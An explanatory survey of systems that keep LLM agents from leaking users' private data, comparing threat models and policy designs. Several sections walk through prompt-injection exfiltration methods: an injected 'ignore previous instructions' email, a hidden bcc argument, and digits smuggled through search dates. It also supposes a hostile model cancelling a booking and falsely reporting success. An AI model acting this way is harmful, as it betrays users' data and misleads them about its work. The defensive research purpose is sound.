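# Confidentiality guarantees for LLM agents when the model is not trusted

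## What a confidentiality guarantee for an agent is

A confidentiality guarantee for an AI agent assures users that the agent will not send their private data to anyone they have not approved, whatever its language model does. An agent uses a large language model (LLM) that repeatedly calls tools, such as a mailbox or an airline's booking service, and reads the results until it has an answer for the user. An agent that handles personal business needs passport numbers, payment details and passwords, and its tools can also send that data to outsiders. Ordinary software around the model provides the guarantee by tracking private data through the agent's work and blocking any transfer that breaks the user's rules.

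*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAAP, a system for controlling what an agent discloses, and illustrates it with a user who asks an assistant to check in for a flight. The airline needs personal details. Suppose one of them is a nine-digit passport number. Later, the user separately asks the assistant to fetch the confirmation from the airline and email it to a friend. Both requests seem harmless, but the confirmation may repeat the passport number, and the user may not think of that when asking for the email.

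The nine-digit passport number has a billion possible values, so it carries about 30 bits of information if all values are equally likely (log2(1,000,000,000) ≈ 29.9). One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities evenly, such as whether the number is above 500 million. Thirty well-chosen questions are enough to identify the number. Counting in bits is useful because an agent can leak data in pieces much smaller than a whole passport number.

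### The agent loop and the runtime

The software around the model is called the runtime, or harness. On each turn of the loop, it assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model returns a sequence of tokens, the word fragments that LLMs read and write. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the runtime uses the structure of this output to determine whether it is an answer for the user or a request to call a tool. For a tool call, the runtime extracts the tool's name and arguments, runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. In the check-in example, the model might first request the booking details, then request a call to the airline's service with the passport number as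 an argument, and finally tell the user that the check-in went through.

The model executes nothing in this cycle. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes a simple implementation. The developer tells the model to write a fixed pattern, such as "action:search_email" followed by search terms, and a few dozen lines of Python scan the output for it, run the search and paste the results into the next prompt. If the code ignores the pattern, no search happens. Every tool call therefore passes through software that a developer wrote and can change, and that software has to enforce any guarantee.

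Data can also leak through routes other than tool calls. Willison points out that an assistant can leak data by displaying an image. If the image's web address contains the passport number, the user's browser sends the number to whoever runs the server. When the model runs on another company's machines, that company also receives everything in the prompt. A runtime that checks only outgoing email leaves both routes open.

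### Prompt injection and honest mistakes

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in data that an agent reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails is from an attacker and contains a sentence telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. The runtime fetches the emails, as it should, and adds them to the conversation. The model may then output a well-formed request to send the user's mail to the attacker, and a runtime without a policy will carry it out.

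In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three conditions that together make this kind of theft possible: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate with the outside. The flight assistant meets all three once it can read an inbox and send mail. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such vulnerabilities between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route through which the data left.

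Data can also leak with no attacker present. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an account of the company's prototypes, describes a user, Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Marco, who is curious about the figures but not yet authorized to see them, has also written to Alex. An agent working alone might well include Priya's figures in its reply to Marco. Microsoft's rule of thumb is that a model's mistake or an injected instruction can also cause any action that an agent can take at a user's request.

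A model cannot be relied on to decline instructions that arrive inside an email, because it reads instructions and data as one stream of tokens. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Programmers can prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which keep command and data apart so that the database never executes the data. An LLM has no comparable division because it predicts the next token from all the text before it. Developers can train a model to favour the user's instructions, or mark untrusted text as data, but the underlying mechanism still does not separate the two, and David C thinks it quite possible that these measures will never fully succeed. That is an unproven judgement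 about current models, but nobody can presently guarantee anything about every run of an agent by relying on the model to behave well. Asking the model whether an email looks suspicious does not solve the problem, because the check exposes the model to the same email.

### Disclosure, policy and labels

A disclosure is a transfer of user data to an outside party. Stanley and colleagues give the examples of emailing the contents of a local file, filling in a web form with details from an email, and logging in to a website with the user's password. Anything derived from private data is also private, so a sentence that mentions the user's date of birth is as private as the date itself. A single call can disclose data to several parties. For example, an email reaches the mail provider as well as the recipient. GAAP treats the model provider like any other outside party.

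The policy states which data may go to which party. In GAAP it is a table in which each row pairs one item of data with one party and records "allow" or "deny". The check-in needs a row that allows the passport number to go to the airline. If there is no row for the passport number and the friend, GAAP pauses and prompts the user before it sends the confirmation.

The runtime cannot reliably apply a policy by inspecting the contents of data, because the passport number might be inside a PDF or a model might have spelled it out in words. Information-flow control instead gives each piece of data a label that records how secret it is or where it came from. The runtime labels data on arrival, gives anything derived from it a label at least as strict, and checks the labels before each tool call.

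Combining data needs a precise rule. Write A ⊑ B if data with label A may flow to a place with label B. When a program computes a result from inputs with labels A and B, the result receives their join, written A ⊔ B, which is the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as both. If the only labels are "public" and "secret", the join is "secret" whenever either input is. Costa and colleagues also use a finer kind of label, the set of people who may read the data, and here the join is the intersection of the sets. Priya's email has the readers {Alex, Priya} and Marco's has {Alex, Marco}. A reply that the model writes after reading both gets the label

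{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the runtime must not send it to Marco on its own authority. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the join would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go.

The same calculation applies to the flight. If the passport number has the readers {user, airline} and the booking reference has {user, airline, friend}, a confirmation that may contain both gets the label {user, airline}, which excludes the friend. The runtime can determine this without opening the confirmation, provided it has kept a record of what the airline received earlier. This caution occasionally causes a false alarm, when the confirmation does not include the passport number.

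Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, explains why the join has to be this label. If a result could have a looser label than one of its inputs, a program could copy a secret *a* to a looser label by computing *a* + *b* with *b* set to zero. If the label were stricter than the join, the system would forbid sending the result to places that may receive each input separately. Denning also requires permission to be transitive, so if data may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may flow from A to C. A sequence of operations is therefore secure when each operation is secure by itself. This lets an agent's runtime check one tool call at a time, without information about what the model will request next.

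### Guarantees and success rates

A deterministic guarantee has the form "under stated assumptions, no run of the agent discloses X to Y unless the policy allows it". Under a probabilistic guarantee, few runs make a disclosure that the policy forbids. "Deterministic" describes the check; the model may still produce different text each time it receives the same prompt. The check depends only on the labels and the policy, so persuasive wording in an injection cannot change its result.

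Filters, judge models (LLMs that assess whether an action looks safe) and safety training all give probabilistic protection. Willison notes that vendors of such products tend to advertise that they catch "95% of attacks", which is a failing grade in web security. If each malicious email has a 5% chance of working and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 20 emails has a 64% chance of at least one success, and one who sends 100 has a chance above 99%. Attackers also learn from their failures, and a catch rate measured on known attacks is weak evidence of how well a defense will catch new ones.

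A deterministic guarantee can fail if its stated assumptions are wrong. If a programmer labels a passport number "public" by mistake, the runtime will release it every time. GAAP's guarantee does not cover private data that the user types directly into the prompt, or the timing of the user's prompts. It also does not ensure that the agent will behave correctly. An injection can still derail the task without violating the guarantee, as long as no unapproved data leaves.

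A runtime that refused every tool call would meet any confidentiality guarantee but be useless, so developers report task success alongside security. Stanley and colleagues found that GAAP blocked every disclosure attack in their tests and reduced task success by at most 10%. Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and injection attacks, and found that it stopped every attack when given suitable policies. With the policy checks off, practical attacks succeeded against Fides and every other design they tried, which is good evidence that the checks provide the protection. Both results come from the systems' own developers, and stopping a finite set of attacks does not by itself establish a claim about all runs, which requires a proof about the runtime.

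### From classified files to language models

The approach is about fifty years old. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), a technical report for MITRE, described a secure computer mathematically. *The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986) restates the two rules that came out of that work. Users may read only material at or below their own clearance, and an untrusted program may not write to a container classified below the level at which it is working. The second rule addressed the risk that a "malicious program" might copy classified information into a container with a lower label. Such a program may have every right to read the file, but the designers did not trust it with where the contents went next, and the model inside an agent is in much the same position.

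Denning's paper generalised the military ranks to any set of labels with a suitable join. A year later, *Certification of programs for secure information flow* (Dorothy and Peter Denning, 1977) described a check that can prove a program's nonconfidential results do not depend on its confidential inputs. The check is simple enough to build into a compiler. Later theorists developed this into noninterference, the property that changing a secret changes nothing an outside observer can see.

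In April 2023, Willison proposed a related separation for language models. It would split an assistant into a privileged model, which requests tool calls but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software, which he called the Controller, would pass data between them using variable names. Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It would make assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and an attacker could still trick the user into copying private data out by hand.

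The quarantined model cannot call a tool, but an injection can still corrupt the value it returns, for instance by substituting the attacker's email address, and a legitimate call may then use that value. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich addressed this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) with a system named CaMeL. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the system stores each value with a record of its sources and permitted readers, and checks those records against a policy at each tool call. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft published Fides the same year as CaMeL, and Microsoft has since added experimental label tracking to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) takes a broader approach and applies a set of protective designs to ten kinds of application.

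Work in 2026 addressed gaps in these systems. GAAP keeps a record of permissions and past disclosures across tasks, which the second half of the flight example requires. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found leaks in CaMeL's tracking and designed a small programming language for agents, with security proofs for the language checked by computer. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to systems of several agents. The designs still differ in their basic trust assumptions. Fides treats the user's messages and the choice of model as trusted, while GAAP assumes an adversary who controls everything the model writes.

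## Deciding what to trust

Building or auditing a confidential agent starts with a threat model, which lists what an attacker may see and control and which parts the designers assume are sound. These parts form the trusted base. The guarantee can fail if any of them fails, but it is meant to hold however everything else behaves. A smaller trusted base makes the guarantee stronger, but the runtime then has more to check and the user often has more questions to answer.

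The same run of the flight check-in can satisfy one system's guarantee and violate another's, depending on what each system trusts. Suppose the assistant sends the passport number to a model on another company's servers, and the model writes the request to the airline. If the threat model counts that company as part of the agent, the airline is the only recipient of the number. Otherwise the company is a recipient too, and the user may have approved only one of the two.

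Current systems differ in what they treat as untrusted. Fides treats the data that tools bring in as untrusted. CaMeL also treats any model that reads this data as untrusted. GAAP treats every model, and the companies that run them, as untrusted.

### Hostile data and a trusted model

Costa and colleagues assume that the model, the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trusted and public. Their attacker can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some tool calls, but cannot see what passes between the runtime and the model. For example, a search of a corporate database returns confidential data from a trusted source, while a search of the public web returns public data that anyone could have written. The web search may also be visible because it changes the website's visitor statistics, so a private search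 term can leak before the agent sends anyone a message.

By default, Fides labels the user's messages "public", the least restrictive label. If a user types a passport number into the request, that label does not stop the agent from sending it to anyone. A developer can choose a stricter label, but whatever the model writes after reading the message then carries that label too.

Fides does not rely on the model to keep secrets. The runtime labels each model output with the join of the labels on everything in the prompt, so a passport number stays private however the model rewords it. But when the model has read only trusted text, Fides treats its tool calls as the user's intention, and a developer may choose to let such calls release private data on the grounds that the release was deliberate. This reasoning fails if the model was sabotaged during training or makes a mistake, even without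 prompt injection.

These assumptions seem reasonable for a company that has a confidentiality contract with its model provider and installs only tools it has vetted. They are harder to defend for a personal assistant whose owner adds tools written by strangers, because each tool's description is in the model's input before the model generates a tool call.

*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, NDSS, February 2026) demonstrates an attack on IsolateGPT, an earlier system that runs each app in its own isolated environment. A user asked for the fare between two streets, and two installed apps could calculate it. The malicious app's description contained an instruction to leave its competitor out of the plan, and the planning model left it out. The user lost only a second quote in this test, but the chosen app also receives the user's destination, so whoever writes an app's description can influence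 which app receives the data. The paper distinguishes a weak threat model, in which descriptions are trusted, from a strong one, in which the attacker writes them. The ACE system is meant to withstand the strong one, but its protection still depends on trusting the user's request and the model that drafts the plan.

### A trusted planner and an untrusted reader

CaMeL reduces the trusted base by building on Willison's split between a privileged and a quarantined model. *CaMeLoT* describes the privileged model as a planner that turns the user's request into a short program in restricted Python, which an interpreter runs. An injection that takes over the quarantined model can change the value it returns but cannot send instructions back to the planner.

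The quarantined model can then be arbitrarily hostile. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a computer-checked example in which the interpreter labels a user's notes private and an incoming email public, and treats the quarantined model's answer as private if any of the model's inputs was private. No request to send the answer gets through, whatever the quarantined model does.

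However, the result depends on what the attacker can observe. If the attacker sees the arguments of refused requests, the example is no longer secure, because those arguments can reveal what was in the notes. Showing only which tool the runtime refused is harmless. An auditor should ask who can read the runtime's error logs, particularly if an outside company stores them.

The planner must be sound, and it is trusted because it never reads hostile text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its planner writes the whole plan before the agent starts using the computer, including branches for what later screenshots might show, and never sees what the quarantined model reports. Untrusted data can still select one of the planned branches, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls "branch steering". It cannot add a new branch, so security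 depends on which branches the planner wrote.

A planner that reads no hostile text can still write a dangerous plan. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, one of which is to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs with the policy checks off, the planner wrote a loop that had a case for each available tool and carried out whatever instructions the file contained. An attacker who controlled the file therefore controlled the tools, even though the planner never saw the attacker's text. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished. Two runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a cooperative model can give an outsider control by taking a request literally.

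CaMeL also assumes that the user's first message is benign. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that attackers in corporate security exercises have used phishing and chat messages to deliver a crafted prompt that plants lasting instructions in the planner. The paper cites studies in which over 30% of users clicked on harmless-looking links, but clicking a link takes less effort than submitting a stranger's prompt, so the figure is weak evidence of how common the attack would be. The assumption can still fail, because a user may well paste an email or a web page into a request, and CaMeL would treat the pasted text as the user's own words. The paper proposes screening the first message for suspicious links and phrases, which would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

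### A hostile model and a hostile provider

Stanley and colleagues assume an adversary who reads everything GAAP sends to the model, controls everything the model writes, and runs some or all of the services the agent uses. GAAP guarantees that this adversary learns no private data except what the user has authorised for the model provider or those services. The threat model covers prompt injection, honest mistakes, sabotaged training, a malicious provider and dishonest tool operators, because GAAP does not rely on the model or the services to behave correctly. If one attacker ran both the model and the airline's website, they would learn only the private data the user had released to either of them.

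GAAP still has a trusted base. It includes the user, who decides what each party may receive, and the runtime, which is about 6,200 lines of Python and keeps its records in ordinary databases on the same machine. It also includes the annotations, short files the runtime reads to determine which outside parties a tool call reaches and which data the tool may later return.

The runtime reads each tool's annotation, so the guarantee depends on the annotation being accurate. The guarantee holds even if the tool's description, which the model reads, is full of injected instructions. GAAP's annotation for sending email identifies the outside party by the recipient's address. If it identified only the email service, a user who let the service handle a passport number would have approved sending it to every possible recipient. Tool operators may be dishonest, so Stanley and colleagues want users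 or an open-source community to check the annotations. GAAP assumes that the output of an unvetted tool may contain anything the tool has received. The prototype's annotation for the file system lets the file system receive all private data without asking the user, so the file system is also part of the trusted base.

Whom users must trust also depends on where the runtime runs. On the user's own computer, GAAP can treat the model provider as untrusted. A provider could instead run GAAP in its own cloud. This would still protect users against prompt injection, but not against the provider, which would control the software doing the checking.

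Other designs that assume a hostile model trust different components. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, in which the agent writes programs in Scala and the Scala compiler checks what each program can access. TACIT trusts the compiler, its own library, the runtime and, optionally, a local model that processes classified data. It assumes that the attacker may control the cloud model and that even the user's prompt may be hostile. A design can therefore distrust one model and trust another, provided that the trusted one runs somewhere the attacker does not control.

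The LLMbda language has a different trusted base. Garby and colleagues prove that secrets do not reach public outputs, whatever code the model writes, except for what an observer can infer from whether a program finishes. The developer of the tool library must label data correctly where it enters and place checks where it leaves. If the developer does so, even a fully compromised model must follow the policy as long as its plan contains no endorsement, a recorded decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. Endorsements weaken the protection of the agent's actions but not the secrecy guarantee.

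However, LLMbda lets a program put secrets into its conversation with the model. This makes the conversation's label stricter, but LLMbda doesn't check whether the model's provider is allowed to read the conversation. A hostile provider could write a bad plan and also keep a copy of the prompt, but LLMbda's guarantee covers only the plan.

GAAP asks users more questions because it does not trust the model provider. In tests over 100 tasks with saved permissions, it asked an average of 1.5 questions per task. Nearly half of these were about sharing data with the model, and leaving them out reduced the average to 0.8.

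### The systems compared

The table lists what each system's confidentiality guarantee relies on. "Implied" marks an assumption that follows from the design but the designers may not have stated.

| Party | Fides | CaMeL | LLMbda | GAAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Trusted | Trusted | Not relied on | Trusted to grant permissions |
| User's prompt | Trusted | Trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Model | Trusted | Planner trusted, quarantined model untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |
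| Model provider | Trusted | Trusted (implied) | Trusted (implied) | Untrusted |
| Tools | Trusted to label data, which may itself be hostile | Results untrusted | Library trusted, outside data untrusted | Services untrusted, file system trusted |
| Tool descriptions | Trusted | Trusted (implied) | Untrusted | Untrusted, but annotations trusted |
| Runtime | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted, with computer-checked proofs | Trusted |
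| Operating system | Trusted (implied) | Trusted (implied) | Trusted (implied) | Trusted (implied) |

All four systems need a sound runtime and operating system. Malware that can read the memory of the user's computer can take the passport number without going through the agent, so labels cannot stop it.

### Why a hostile planner needs stricter checks

A plan can leak a secret without copying it. Suppose a plan searches a travel site for hotels in Rome if the passport number is above 500 million and in Paris otherwise. Either search contains only public words, but the site's owner learns one of the number's roughly 30 bits. A leak through the branch a program takes is called an implicit flow.

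An honest planner has little reason to write such a plan for a flight check-in, but a hostile planner has a strong one, because the runtime blocks the simpler method of copying the number into a message. How much the runtime has to track therefore depends on the threat model.

Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy for Fides, a property that covers copying data and computing with it but not implicit flows. They accept that someone who can see the sequence of tool calls may infer limited information from it. They argue that a stronger property would ban nearly every publicly visible write once the agent has read something secret. Their compromise is sensible if the model is trustworthy, but if the attacker writes the plan, the leak is limited only by the number of branches in the plan and the number of calls the runtime allows.

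CaMeL checks some branches, but Garby and colleagues found secret-dependent branches that it misses. An attacker who controls only the data can exploit this gap only if an honest planner happens to write a suitable branch, whereas a hostile planner can write one deliberately. Because GAAP and LLMbda do not assume an honest planner, they have to track how secrets influence branches as well as values. GAAP also has to hide refused calls from the attacker, since a refusal that depends on a secret reveals something about that secret.

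Stricter tracking also flags harmless plans. A user might ask an agent to email a flatmate if the user's bank balance is too low to pay the rent this week. The email reveals something about the balance to the flatmate, as the user wants. A runtime that tracks implicit flows cannot distinguish this from theft, so it has to block the email or ask the user.

### Why secrecy can survive a hostile model and correct action cannot

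GAAP guarantees confidentiality but not correct action, because a runtime can keep data private by blocking calls. If the model tries to send the user's passport number to a stranger, the runtime blocks the call. But blocking calls cannot make a hostile model take a required action, such as checking the user in for a flight.

Two of the rules that Costa and colleagues give for Fides make the difference precise. The confidentiality rule lets data through a channel if everyone who can read the channel may also read the data. If R is the set of people who can read the channel and S is the set allowed to read the data, the condition is

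R ⊆ S.

The guarantee does not depend on who proposed the call. However many calls a hostile model proposes, the ones that pass the check will contain only data that their recipients are allowed to see.

The rule for consequential actions, such as sending money, requires both the choice of tool and its arguments to come from trusted sources. Write T for trusted and U for untrusted. If the model itself is untrusted, everything it writes has the label U, and combining this with trusted data gives

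T ⊔ U = U.

The runtime would then refuse every consequential action, including the ones the user wanted. To get any work done, somebody has to trust the model or approve each action personally.

In the flight example, the user has allowed the booking reference and passport number to go to the airline. A hostile model could use them to cancel the booking. GAAP would allow the cancellation call because its permissions specify which data may go to which party, and the user has approved the airline for this data. The model could also skip the check-in and report that it had succeeded.

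Even an honest model can take a wrong action without breaking any secrecy rule. In AgentDojo's banking tests, a user asks the agent to pay according to the instructions in a file, and the attacker replaces the file's contents with a fraudulent payment request. This attack succeeded against Garby and colleagues' agent in two of 1,296 attacked runs. A genuine bill and a forged one carry the same labels, so label tracking can prevent the theft only by blocking all payments based on the file. Stanley and colleagues suggest combining GAAP with a system that protects the agent's actions, but that protection would depend on the added system's trust assumptions.

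### What GAAP does not guarantee

GAAP treats the user's prompt as public, so it does not protect private data typed there. The user should ask "Given my age, am I eligible to vote?" and let the runtime look up the date of birth, rather than ask "As a 20-year-old, am I eligible to vote?" The names of stored items are public too. An item called "insulin dose" would reveal a medical condition to the provider even if the dose itself stayed private. Users can reject a name that reveals too much.

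The adversary also learns when and in what order the user sends prompts. A provider that receives a check-in request every Monday morning can infer that the user travels weekly, even if it never sees the user's passport number.

Finally, GAAP does not protect the integrity of the user's data or the system, so a hostile model could cancel the flight booking.

Stanley and colleagues left CaMeL out of their attack tests, partly because running it would have meant putting the private data in the prompt, where CaMeL could not guarantee its secrecy. They found that GAAP blocked attacks that succeeded against other systems, but they compared it with an unprotected agent, a judge model and Conseca, a system in which an isolated model writes the policy. The tests therefore do not show how CaMeL would have fared against the same attacks under its own assumptions.

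## Writing the policy and asking the user

A runtime enforces its policy exactly as written, including any mistakes. In the flight example, the airline may receive the passport number and booking reference, but the friend may receive only the booking reference. Fides, CaMeL and GAAP each express this rule differently, which affects who can write it and which mistakes are easy to make.

### Three forms of the same rule

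In Fides, a developer attaches a set of authorised readers to each piece of data. The passport number's readers are {user, airline} and the booking reference's are {user, airline, friend}, so a confirmation that may contain both cannot go to the friend. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) builds on Fides and calls this check "permitted flow". The same check applies to every tool that sends data.

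However, Kolluri and colleagues also allow a call to a sending tool under an alternative rule, "trusted action", if the agent decided on the call using only trusted data. The user asked for the confirmation to go to the friend, so if the planner has read nothing untrusted, this rule lets the email go out with the passport number in it. An auditor should check which of the two rules applies to each sending tool.

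CaMeL attaches conditions to tools, using its records of where each value came from and who may receive it. A rule of this kind for the flight example might be:

send_email(to, body) may run if the user supplied "to", and "to" is a permitted reader of everything in "body".

The condition on where the address came from covers cases that a set of readers cannot. Willison discusses a CaMeL plan that uses the quarantined model to find Bob's address in the latest email and then sends a message to that address. Whoever sent the email can choose the address, so the policy should treat the address as untrusted. Garby and colleagues express a simpler condition in LLMbda: if the body of a message is secret, the recipient must be on an approved list.

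The guarantee depends on developers writing a correct and complete policy for every tool, a drawback that Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA*, a paper on agents that keep data between requests. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL*, CaMeL by default rejects any call whose arguments contain untrusted data, even indirectly. The airline's reply comes from outside, so this default would block the email to the friend even if the reply contained no passport number. *Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes sorting calls into risk tiers and asking the user to confirm only the riskier ones. Its lowest tier covers read-only actions on public or "open" data, which is sensible for listing calendar events. But a web search is also read-only, and it discloses the search terms, so a tier has to account for what a call sends as well as what it reads.

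GAAP stores the rule as rows in a permissions database:

| Data item | Outside party | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Passport number | Airline | Allow |
| Booking reference | Airline | Allow |
| Booking reference | Friend's email address | Allow |
| Passport number | Friend's email address | Deny |

A call that may disclose several items needs an "allow" row for each of them, so the last row blocks the confirmation. Write A(d) for the set of parties that have an "allow" row for item d. A call that sends items d₁ to dₙ to party p passes if

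p ∈ A(d₁) ∩ … ∩ A(dₙ).

This is the same intersection that Fides computes from its sets of readers, so the two forms can express the same rules about who receives what. In practice, a Fides developer labels the data in advance, while a GAAP user fills in the table one answer at a time. CaMeL's conditions can express more, but each one is a small program that somebody has to write correctly.

### Annotations and the recipients of a tool call

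A runtime can't enforce a policy about recipients unless it can identify them. Stanley and colleagues point out that saving a file to cloud storage reveals it to the storage company, whereas sending an email reveals the message to both the email provider and the recipient. A tool's interface lists its arguments, such as "to", "subject" and "body", but not the parties who will see them.

GAAP gets this information from the tool's annotation. For email, the annotation gives the "to" argument as the identifier of the outside party and lists the subject and body as arguments the tool may later return in its output. Stanley and colleagues report that annotating a server takes minutes.

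An annotation can identify the party as the whole server, as one tool, or as a value computed from the arguments. With the email annotation, GAAP might ask the user whether to share the contents of feedback.txt with user@example.com. This question doesn't mention the email provider, which also receives the file. Users who don't want their provider to see something have to remember this themselves.

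Without annotations, GAAP makes the most conservative assumption. Instead of asking about feedback.txt, it would ask the user for permission to share all filesystem contents with everyone the email server can reach. Stanley and colleagues call this question unreasonable. GAAP still sends nothing without permission, but a user who needs to send the email may approve far more than the task requires.

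A wrong annotation is more dangerous than a missing one. Suppose the developer of an email tool adds a "bcc" argument for hidden copies, and nobody updates the annotation. The user has already allowed the passport number to go to the airline's check-in address. An injected instruction leads the model to write an email to that address with the passport number in the body and the attacker's address in "bcc".

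GAAP correctly labels the body as containing the passport number. It reads the annotation, takes the recipient from "to", and finds the row that allows the passport number to go to the airline. The call passes every check and runs without GAAP asking the user, and the mail server delivers a copy to the attacker. GAAP's records show a disclosure to the airline only. One remedy would be to refuse any call with an argument that the annotation doesn't list, since the annotation already includes the expected arguments.

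Annotations can also be wrong about what data a tool returns. Stanley and colleagues' annotation for a food-ordering tool specifies that the reply may repeat the ordered items but not the password. If somebody wrongly specified that the airline's check-in tool does not return the passport number, GAAP would not connect the confirmation with the passport number. It could still ask whether to share the confirmation with the friend, but the question would not show that the confirmation contained the passport number, and the "deny" row would have no effect.

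### Policies that developers write in advance

Experts can read and test a policy written before the agent runs, but its writer has to anticipate every task. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, give the example of an email from an employee asking the agent's user to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Forwarding them is appropriate if the user has told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails, but not if the user only wanted the mailbox sorted. A fixed rule about forwarding will be wrong in one of these cases.

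Tsai and Bagdasarian tested two fixed policies on 20 file and email tasks. With no policy, the agent completed 14.0 tasks on average. With a policy that blocked every action that changes anything, it completed none, because every task required writing something. With a policy that allowed everything except deletion, it completed 12.2, but the policy failed to stop inappropriate actions. A careful developer would write a policy between these extremes, so the test is weak evidence about how good a fixed policy can be.

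### Policies that a model writes for each task

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, has a language model write a new policy for each request. The model receives the request, the tools' documentation and context the developer has marked as trusted, such as email addresses and file names. It doesn't receive the contents of emails, which an attacker could have written. Ordinary code then checks each action the agent proposes against the policy. If the code refuses an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which can try something else.

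In one example, the user asks the agent to find unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. The resulting policy forbids deleting email and allows sending it only when the sender is Alice, the recipient's address is at work.com, and the subject contains "urgent". The policy also includes a plain English explanation for people to review.

Even in this short example, the explanation and the rule differ. The explanation limits recipients to the work contacts in the user's email list, but the rule accepts any address at work.com. The conditions are regular expressions, patterns that the code matches against text, which are easy to get wrong. For instance, a pattern meant to accept work.com addresses also matches "alice@work.com.attacker.example" unless it marks the end of the address. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, possibly automated ones, to check that explanations match rules,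 and suggest a simpler language for the conditions.

With Conseca, the agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks, about as many as with the permissive fixed policy. It refused to forward the security emails unless the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This is encouraging evidence that a model can adapt a policy to the task, but the tasks were synthetic and Tsai and Bagdasarian call the results preliminary.

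Conseca guarantees that no tool action runs outside the current task's policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) classifies this as deterministic enforcement of non-deterministic policies. The same request can produce a strict policy on one run and a loose one on the next, and the code will enforce either. The paper objects that the design implicitly assumes the model writing the policy is safe, which undermines the guarantee. This objection is serious for confidentiality, because users who want to know whether their passport number can reach a stranger would have to predict what policy the model will write.

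Developers can improve the policies by giving the model more context, but this also gives attackers more places to insert instructions. If the model sees the addresses in a monitored company domain, it can restrict recipients to myteam@work.com instead of everyone at work.com. But an email address can be long enough to contain an attacker's instructions. The model also can't predict what a task will need when the answer is in data it isn't allowed to read, as when the user asks the agent to do whatever the manager's email requests.

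Conseca checks each action separately, so an agent under an attacker's control could work out what the policy probably allows and split a forbidden action into permitted steps. For example, if the policy allows hotel searches, the agent could encode the digits of the passport number in the dates of several searches. Conseca's prototype matches the text of the arguments and doesn't track where the text came from, so it wouldn't connect the dates with the passport.

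### Asking the user

GAAP starts with an empty permissions database and saves the user's answers in it, so users do not have to answer the same question twice. Users can also allow a disclosure "just once", and GAAP then records the disclosure but stores no permission. They can revoke a permission at any time, but this does not retrieve data already sent.

GAAP asked the user an average of 1.5 questions per task across 100 tasks, which were the 20 in Stanley and colleagues' test suite and 80 variations that a language model produced. A version of Conseca that could also consult the user asked an average of only 0.2 questions per task. Stanley and colleagues explain that Conseca's agent often decided for itself that a disclosure was safe. Asking few questions is therefore not a merit in itself, since the agent may be making decisions in the user's place.

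Without stored permissions, GAAP asked 3.8 questions per task. One early task accounted for 57 questions, 14 of them about sharing data with the model. Stored permissions reduced that task's total to 7, which made up roughly a fifth of the saving across all tasks. The variations also resembled the original tasks, which favours a system that remembers answers. Someone who uses the agent for unrelated errands would probably see more questions. The researchers answered the questions with preset permissions or by hand, so the experiment measured how often GAAP asks but not how carefully people answer.

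Label tracking can also reduce approvals in systems that ask the user about every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues ran agents on AgentDojo with o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, and counted approvals on the tasks the agents completed. An agent that asked before every consequential call needed an average of 48.2 approvals per run of the benchmark. Adding labels and asking only when a call failed its policy check reduced the average to 32.4, and Fides needed 18.8.

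Prudentia, the agent built by Kolluri and colleagues, plans around the policy and can ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each call that depends on it. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, one approval of the email can replace ten separate approvals. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar blanket approval for releasing private data. They argue that whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation, so the user should judge each call.

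Frequent questions can lead to confirmation fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them. Costa and colleagues cite this as a weakness of defences that rely on human approval. Tsai and Bagdasarian hypothesise that policies adapted to the task would reduce it, but they did not test this with users. Kolluri and colleagues support the concern with studies from 2011 and 2016, which predate LLM agents, so they don't measure how often people approve an agent's requests unread.

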